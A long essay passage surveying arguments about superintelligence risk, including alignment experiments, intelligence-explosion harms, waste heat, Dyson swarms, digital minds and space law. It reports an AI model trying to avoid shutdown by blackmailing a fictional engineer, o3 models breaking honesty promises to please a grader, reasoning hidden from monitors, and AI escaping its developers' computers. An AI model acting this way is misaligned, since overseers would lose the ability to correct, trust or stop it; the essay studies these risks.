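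On a small scale, machine-learning systems have already learned things their designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray.

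Engineers normally fix such faults when they see them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work with a superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals would behave well until nobody could stop it, and there would be no second attempt. They therefore want a worldwide ban on building one. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a skeptical review in Mindplex, says they acknowledge that a ban seems extreme. It also quotes a footnote in which they agree that minds from Earth should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", but without rushing.

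The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe. He argued that an AI could have somewhat wrong goals without wanting to kill anyone, just as children can reject some of their parents' values without wanting to kill them. He also thought evolution was a poor comparison, because developers can test a model in thousands of situations and correct the problems they find, whereas evolution is unguided and has no such checks.

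Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, criticized the claim that developers get only one attempt. The claim makes sense if AI leaps from harmless to unstoppable, she argued, but the book does little to show that it will. If AI improves gradually, developers get many chances to learn from systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped. The Hugging Face attack looks like one of those chances.

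Both criticisms weaken the word "everyone" in the title more than the case for worry. Testing helps only if good behaviour in a test is evidence of good goals, and a system clever enough to recognize the test can pass it for other reasons. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection to what an average human would. He is still very worried about future models.

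### Does alignment training work?

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model cares about what its developers want or about what its grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training.) Normally nobody can tell the difference, because the grader is supposed to reward what the developers want. So the team made the two disagree:

1. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.
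2. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set it was the other way round.
3. They gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
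|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader would reward. The team used invented documents because a model that reads about the grader's wishes in its instructions may suspect a test. One model did suspect a test, and decided to side with users because the graders would reward that.

This is good evidence for step 3, but it has limits. The versions tested had no safety training, unlike those customers use. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the results come mainly from one training run. A model that seeks high scores also differs from the dangerous mind described in the book, since it might seek nothing more as long as somebody keeps scoring it. But such a model would do very well on alignment tests, and Højmark and colleagues point out that it has nothing to guide it when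 no grader is watching and might eventually try to take control of the scoring.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

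They then tried a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This cut misbehaviour to about zero with a small fraction of the data, even though the model had never practised resisting temptation itself. The model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

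So alignment training can carry over to situations unlike those in the training data, but how often it does is less clear. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest why both reports could be right. They gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

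The encouraging results also don't resolve the problem Højmark found. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Checking what models are doing is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning will miss more of what it does.

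AI might help fix faults in other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But benchmarks can measure all ten of these faults, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares most fear a fault that looks like good behaviour on every benchmark.

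### How a runaway makes it worse

An intelligence explosion would make all of this harder, and Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which it could lead to harm.

The simplest way is for dangers to arrive faster than defences. An AI could help design both a virus and the vaccine against it, but the virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to billions of others. Faster thinking speeds up the design of both but does little to speed up delivery of the vaccine. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security, because both can act at machine speed.

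People could also lose control of the AI. As machines take over AI research, humans have fewer chances to spot a problem and gradually lose the expertise to understand it. A misaligned system could then corrupt its successors, as Ord warned. It might also escape from its developers' computers and keep running elsewhere as a network of copies that would be hard to shut down. Losing control is the most direct route to the book's ending, and Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results.

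Finally, an intelligence explosion could destroy the balance of power between people. A country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one within months. Its rivals, seeing this coming, might attack first. Even an obedient AI would be enough to cause this if the wrong people controlled it.

The team also gives reasons why things might go better. If AI's progress is uneven, or new technology has to wait for experiments and supply chains, people will have more time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research, but people would have to trust the AI systems doing it.

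### Why everything else would die too

A superintelligence whose only goal was to get rid of people could leave other species unharmed, perhaps by using an engineered virus that killed only humans. The danger to all life comes from the industry the machines might build afterwards. The owners of human industry have some reason not to ruin the planet, because they have to breathe and eat. Machines wouldn't have that reason, since they don't need air, food or mild weather.

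Such minds could destroy life on Earth through waste heat alone. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. This is trivial today because Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. But power use would equal the absorbed sunlight after only 12.6 doublings.

| Doublings of today's power use | Heat added per square metre of Earth | Comparison |
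|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 watts | |
| 7 | 5 watts | more than the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide |
| 11 | 80 watts | the oceans begin to evaporate without limit |
| 12.6 | about 240 watts | equal to the sunlight Earth absorbs |

A planet that has to get rid of twice as much heat must radiate at a temperature 2^¼, or 1.19, times as high. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, so it would rise to about 342 K, or 69°C. The actual warming would be much greater, because hot oceans release water vapour, which traps more heat. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre into space. Earth already absorbs 240, so doubling that would exceed the limit, and the oceans would keep warming until they had evaporated.

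At the pace of recent decades, 12.6 doublings would take more than four centuries. The doublings would take four years if machines built machines at the rate Ellery assumed for his lunar factories, which triple every six months.

The calculation assumes that the power comes from fusion, fission or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because they use energy that Earth absorbs anyway, but they would shade plants. Machines would have good reasons to stop before the oceans boiled, since computers work badly in the heat and there is far more energy in space.

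Even if the machines moved to space, they might still take Earth apart, because a planet is a convenient supply of building material. Doing so would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week. *On eating the sun* recommends using the Sun instead, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Sun has 333,000 times Earth's mass, but lifting all of it out of the Sun's gravity would take tens of millions of years of the Sun's output. Microbes that live kilometres underground on chemical energy could outlast the forests by a very long time, but they could not survive Earth being taken apart.

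### Would a superintelligence leave Earth some sunlight?

A Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe building from Mercury, would block our sunlight. The swarm would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, so Earth would be dark but not cold. Plants can't grow on infrared, and nearly everything else on the surface depends on them for food.

Leaving a gap for Earth would cost the swarm very little. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius at a distance of 149.6 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that hits it is

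6,371² ÷ (4 × 149,600,000²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than one part in two billion. Over a year, the swarm would give up about 0.014 seconds' worth of sunlight.

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence that cares nothing for life on Earth has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare us. He was answering people who conclude that superintelligences would leave us alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Arnault could give you $77 without noticing, but he would need some reason to want to.

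Yudkowsky argues that trade wouldn't protect us either. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the theory assumes that both countries will continue to exist. It doesn't show that trading with a neighbour is always more profitable than taking the neighbour's land. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, for trade with us to be more profitable than taking our resources, we would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce something that a superintelligence values more than whatever it could make from the same sunlight itself.

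Critics noted that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Yudkowsky's side replied that Arnault chooses the causes, and that you are probably not one of them. But humanity differs from a billion other possible charities because we are already here, so a superintelligence has to do something with us.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the best-known reply. He accepts that an AI would not spare humans just because doing so would take few resources, but he doubts that its concern for them would be exactly zero. People routinely care a little about weaker creatures, and AI systems learn from human writing and get some training in kindness. If sparing humans would take only one part in two billion of the available resources, very slight concern would be enough.

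That estimate is too low, though. A gap in the swarm would restore Earth's sunlight, but waste heat from the rest of the swarm would also reach us as a roughly equal amount of infrared. Earth would then absorb at least twice as much energy as now, and the oceans would boil, as in the first example. One solution is a reflecting screen between Earth and the swarm, with a hole for the Sun. At 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, the screen would need about one thirty-thousandth of the swarm's area. A better design might take fewer resources, but this one raises the estimate more than 60,000-fold.

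Sparing Earth could also slow the machines down, since their first factories would be here. A year's delay would put about two parts in ten billion of the reachable Universe permanently out of reach, which matters to a mind that wants all of it. That loss is still tiny, so Christiano's argument still holds, but only if the AI cares about us noticeably more than the first calculation suggests.

The AI would also have to care about the right thing. If it were slightly fond of something *like* humans, it might keep a few of us in comfortable captivity or replace us with simpler creatures that are easier to please. Vinge thought such fates might be more frightening than extinction.

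Other critics argue that an AI might rather make a deal than fight, because people would resist if machines tried to kill them. This is convincing while humans can still do serious damage, but the argument weakens as the machines grow stronger. A superintelligence might also treat us well for the sake of its reputation, in case it later meets others like itself, though they might learn little from how it treated the helpless. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. It would then have reason to behave as it thought the other wanted, though it could only guess what that was.

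Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that a large Solar System does not protect us unless the machines care about us or need us. Whether they would care a little depends on their training, and the experiments with Claude and o3 are better evidence about that than the analogy with Arnault's wealth.

### How likely is it?

Estimates of the risk range from well under 1 per cent to near certainty. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a median 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. In late 2023, a survey of thousands of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Both predate the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed some respondents' views.

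According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk. In November, Forbes Australia reported that Christiano had told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

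These numbers are opinions, since there are no past superintelligences to check them against. They also measure different things. The survey counted people losing power for good, the tournament counted only extinction, and the book's estimate applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. Machines that took over might also let people live. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of a takeover that killed most humans at 11 per cent. He therefore gave most people about an even chance of surviving a takeover, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares give them almost none.

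## Would a Universe filled with machine minds be worth having?

Nearly all starlight goes to waste, in the sense that nobody uses it for anything. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives it could support instead. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own:

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. Machines running on the light of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
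3. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ a second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
4. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ possible lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹. He also made a more cautious estimate, with no simulated people and only ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

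Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The earlier figure for cosmic expansion leads to a similar conclusion. If each year of waiting puts two parts in ten billion of the reachable Universe out of reach, a 50-year pause in AI would lose one part in 100 million. The pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than that, after allowing for other dangers in those 50 years, such as nuclear war.

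The calculation leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone and then fill the galaxies, which might stay empty if an asteroid killed everyone instead. This could be almost as bad as the asteroid, or hardly a loss at all on Bostrom's scale, depending on what the machine minds were like.

### Do people who may never exist count?

Bostrom's argument assumes that failing to create a happy person is a real loss, that such losses add up, and that they matter as much in a billion years as today. Many philosophers reject the first assumption. On a "person-affecting" view, we have duties to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. In 2003 Bostrom worked out that, on this view, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease.

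He added that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, perhaps because a Singularity brings a cure for ageing. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. Those people need humanity to survive, but they also need the technology to arrive before they die, which gives them a reason to want speed that does not follow from Bostrom's total of future lives.

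Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case old age and disease. In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. A threshold that high assumes that survivors would live about 33 times as long as they otherwise would have. Bostrom did not call such a risk acceptable, and his later models account for the diminishing value of extra years. In these models, the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

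Häggström, who also criticized Anthropic's 14-day wait, criticized this paper in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a better one.

One weakness of the surgery comparison is that patients choose the risk and risk only their own lives. People alive now also care about more than how long they live. A woman who leaves money to her grandchildren cares what happens after her death, and a person-affecting view ought to count that preference because she already exists. The total view also has a problem, because it implies that a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction matters more than ending all the poverty in the world today.

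### The case for handing over

Moravec thought people could be proud of machines that replaced them, and he gave his reason in *The Universal Robot*. Humans inherit DNA from their parents and language, skills and knowledge from other people, and this cultural inheritance now contains far more information than the DNA. An intelligent robot could carry that culture on without a human body. He therefore saw robots as our children, who would learn our skills and share our goals. Humans would keep Earth as a nature reserve, paid for from space, while the machines expanded into the rest of the Universe. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, in an extract kept by Elon University, he said more bluntly that progress, like evolution, is inflicted on people.

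Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over. He gave his argument to Patel in four steps:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
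4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only what will happen, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. Animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds can understand and redesign one another. He ranks the change from copying to design with the formation of stars and the origin of life. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor, and that a species shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because it got here first. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", although he told Patel that some versions would be bad.

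Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them comforting. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would not want to hand power to a generation of them just because they were our descendants. He also argued that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have been right that the tsar governed badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He suggested treating AI the way good parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan their children's careers, but they make a serious effort to raise them to be honest and unwilling to do harm.

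Sutton replied that change should be voluntary. That is a decent principle, but it fits badly with his fourth step. If the most intelligent beings gain power whatever anyone else wants, people will be succeeded even if they refuse.

### How much of our values would have to survive?

Yudkowsky has no objection to strange successors. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 2009, he wrote that he would be happy with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand. His claim is that we won't get such a galaxy by letting go. Unless a future inherits human values in detail, he argued, it will contain almost nothing of worth, because losing a single value can be enough to ruin it. He gave three examples:

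- A mind has every human value except the dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it really does either. It spends its existence in a pleasant delusion.
- A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

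Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because it needs only enough curiosity to find a good option. Someone with 10,000 dinners left could try fifty dishes, pick the best and eat it 9,950 times. People don't do this, because evolution happened to give us a taste for novelty itself. Moravec had described a character who moves from a brain into a computer and then turns down his own boredom so that he can work on longer problems. Moravec presented this as an improvement, but it is also a first step toward Yudkowsky's first example.

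*On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, defends the milder view that values are easy to get wrong when first written down, but that a complete description of them would be fairly robust. If an AI cared about everything we care about and also about paperclips, the world could still be good, as long as looking after us took few resources away from the paperclips. One commenter added that something can be plentiful without being anybody's goal, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world.

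The commenter has a point, since almost any group of capable minds would probably learn and cooperate. But a by-product lasts only as long as the method that produces it is the most efficient one. Power companies, for example, stop making carbon dioxide when they switch to solar panels. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for a single mind that pursues one formula to the limit. It is weaker for minds trained on human writing, which pick up a lot of our values, though less reliably than he thinks necessary. If getting most of the values right produces most of the worth, the prospects are much better than his essay suggests. He gave examples where it doesn't, but no way to tell how common such cases are.

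The essay ends with a list of what he would want in a civilisation, which can also serve as a test for successors. They should be conscious and enjoy their experiences, which should be varied and about something real. They should also learn, discover and choose freely. Nothing on the list requires a human body. Moravec's robots and Sutton's could both pass, but neither man explained what would make them pass.

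### A civilisation with nobody in it

The first item on that list is the hardest to check. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* quoted by Slate Star Codex, Bostrom imagined "a Disneyland with no children", a society full of technological marvels in which no one is conscious.

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, argued that competition could, without anyone wanting it, go on producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating every kind of being we care about. Suppose that conscious and unconscious machines start out in equal numbers, but consciousness takes a little extra computing power, so the conscious machines grow 1 per cent less in each generation. After 1,000 generations there are about 23,000 unconscious machines for every conscious one. Bostrom thought that in some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed what competition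 rewards.

The example assumes that thinking does not require consciousness. But consciousness may come automatically with certain kinds of thinking, in which case competition could not remove it without removing the thinking too. Nobody knows which is true, because there is no agreed account of what makes anything conscious.

Moravec's story about the character who turned down his boredom describes how people might join their machine descendants, and also suggests that a machine could be conscious. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that produces the same signals, connects the program and removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. The patient is awake throughout and never notices a change, so it is hard to name a moment when consciousness could have stopped.

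But the story assumes that consciousness carries over to the program. If the program reproduces every signal, the patient will go on reporting that all is well, whether or not they still experience anything. The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of reasoning in 1980, pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. A defender can answer that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, since a simulated sum is a real sum, but the two sides disagree about which comparison is right.

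Asking the machines whether they have feelings won't help much either, because commercial pressures could determine their answers whatever the truth is. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe two such pressures in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will build some that act as if they do. Companies also want to avoid awkward questions about rights, so they may train AI systems to deny having feelings.

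Bostrom's estimate of the stakes depends heavily on the answer. If programs can be conscious, a second's delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives. If only biological brains can, it means 10¹³ fewer. In that case, a Universe full of computers would be worth no more than an empty one to anyone who thinks that only conscious beings matter. The total also depends on how to count copies. A million identical programs having the same pleasant thought might count as a million good lives or as only one.

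*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers the possibility that machines, if they can be conscious, could benefit far more than we do from the same resources. If a digital person could live as well as a human on a thousandth of the energy, a policy of doing the most good with each joule would give all the energy to digital people. That could be a disaster for humans, but ignoring the digital people's welfare could be a moral catastrophe.

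### What if most of the new lives are bad?

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that the new lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could easily provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to. Farmers could give chickens better lives, but most of the more than 70 billion they kill each year have spent a short life in a crowded shed. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same comparison. Breeders selected chickens to grow as fast as possible, and the owners of digital minds would have similar reasons to design them for output.

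This is frightening because of the same numbers that make the future look valuable. If just one in a billion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people were miserable, that would be 10²⁹ people, more than ten billion billion times the number alive today.

One reply is that the other 999,999,999 in every billion would be fine. That is enough for someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering, but someone who thinks no amount of pleasure for one person justifies the torture of another might still prefer the galaxies to stay empty.

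A better reply is that the designer of a digital worker could leave out pain, an option farmers never had because chickens evolved to feel it. This may be harder than it sounds. Moravec proposed robots with a "pain" system that makes them less likely to repeat whatever led to a collision, and today's AI systems learn in a broadly similar way. Presumably that doesn't hurt, but we would need to understand consciousness to be sure.

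MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest legal minimums for minds that might be conscious. Such a mind should be able to state its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reason and ask to leave its situation. The law might also forbid restarting a saved copy that had objected to being restarted. They oppose granting every possible right, because some would make an AI takeover easier. If each copy had a vote, for example, whoever copied themselves fastest would win every election. But an AI that can own property and make contracts has less reason to seize what it wants.

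Laws like these might work on Earth, but a complaint from the nearest large galaxy would take 2.5 million years to arrive. Any protection for minds that far away would have to be built into the minds that set out, so the important decisions about protection have to be made before the first launch.

### Who gets to decide?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a few people could make those decisions early and that others might never be able to reverse them. They expect this to happen in two stages.

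The first is a race for the Solar System. A country with a temporary lead in technology could use it to take resources that nobody owns, and become far richer than everyone else without fighting. They compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still has most of that land. There is much more to take in space, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth.

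The second stage is competition for the stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrives first would keep it. However, a commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* expects a superintelligence on Earth would have a good chance against a less intelligent rival who controlled a Dyson swarm.

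The main law on the subject is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a 1967 agreement usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, for the benefit of all countries.
- Article II forbids any nation to appropriate a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or "by any other means".
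- Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.
- Article XVI lets a state leave the treaty on one year's notice.

The treaty doesn't explicitly cover who owns material that a company digs up. According to New Space Economy, a trade site, the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let companies extract and keep it. Under Article VIII, launching an object into space doesn't change who owns it, and this also applies to things built on a celestial body. A company could therefore own every mirror in a Dyson swarm, and so capture most of the sunlight, without claiming any territory.

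The year's notice offers little protection either, because on Ellery's optimistic schedule a lunar industry would grow ninefold before the withdrawal took effect. The treaty binds states, so it would not restrain a misaligned AI that answered to none of them.

Nobody has seriously tested these gaps yet. McGill University's *After Artemis II* points out that the Artemis II astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 but neither landed nor extracted anything. That may change soon. According to the Space Settlement Institute, which campaigns for property rights in space, SpaceX announced in February that it wants a self-sustaining lunar city within a decade. By contrast, Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues for keeping space as a commons that no company can own.

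MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to act before anyone has much to lose. They suggest a temporary ban on owning space resources, or one that starts when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They would also allow missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international agreement. Their best argument for acting early is that nobody yet knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but the winner will have no reason to share afterwards. This argument works for governments that would be satisfied with a few billion stars. Anyone who thinks that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, as Bostrom's calculation implies, would value the two options equally.

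One objection is that people in 2026 know too little to make rules for other galaxies and should leave the matter to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that by then a few people may control both the superintelligence and the resources, and would be unlikely to ask it to take those resources away from them. The 1967 treaty supports both sides. It has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, which shows that early rules can last, but its drafters did not foresee companies mining asteroids, and a bad rule could last just as long. *Space governance*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, accepts that early work could matter but says the route to real influence is much less clear than for other problems.

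A temporary ban on leaving the Solar System avoids most of this objection, because it only delays settlement and leaves every other decision open. Even a century's wait would lose only a tiny part of the reachable Universe, and people who hope to benefit in their own lifetimes would still have the Sun's entire output. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because a single launch could start a chain of self-copying probes, and anything sent after a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would have to be even faster.
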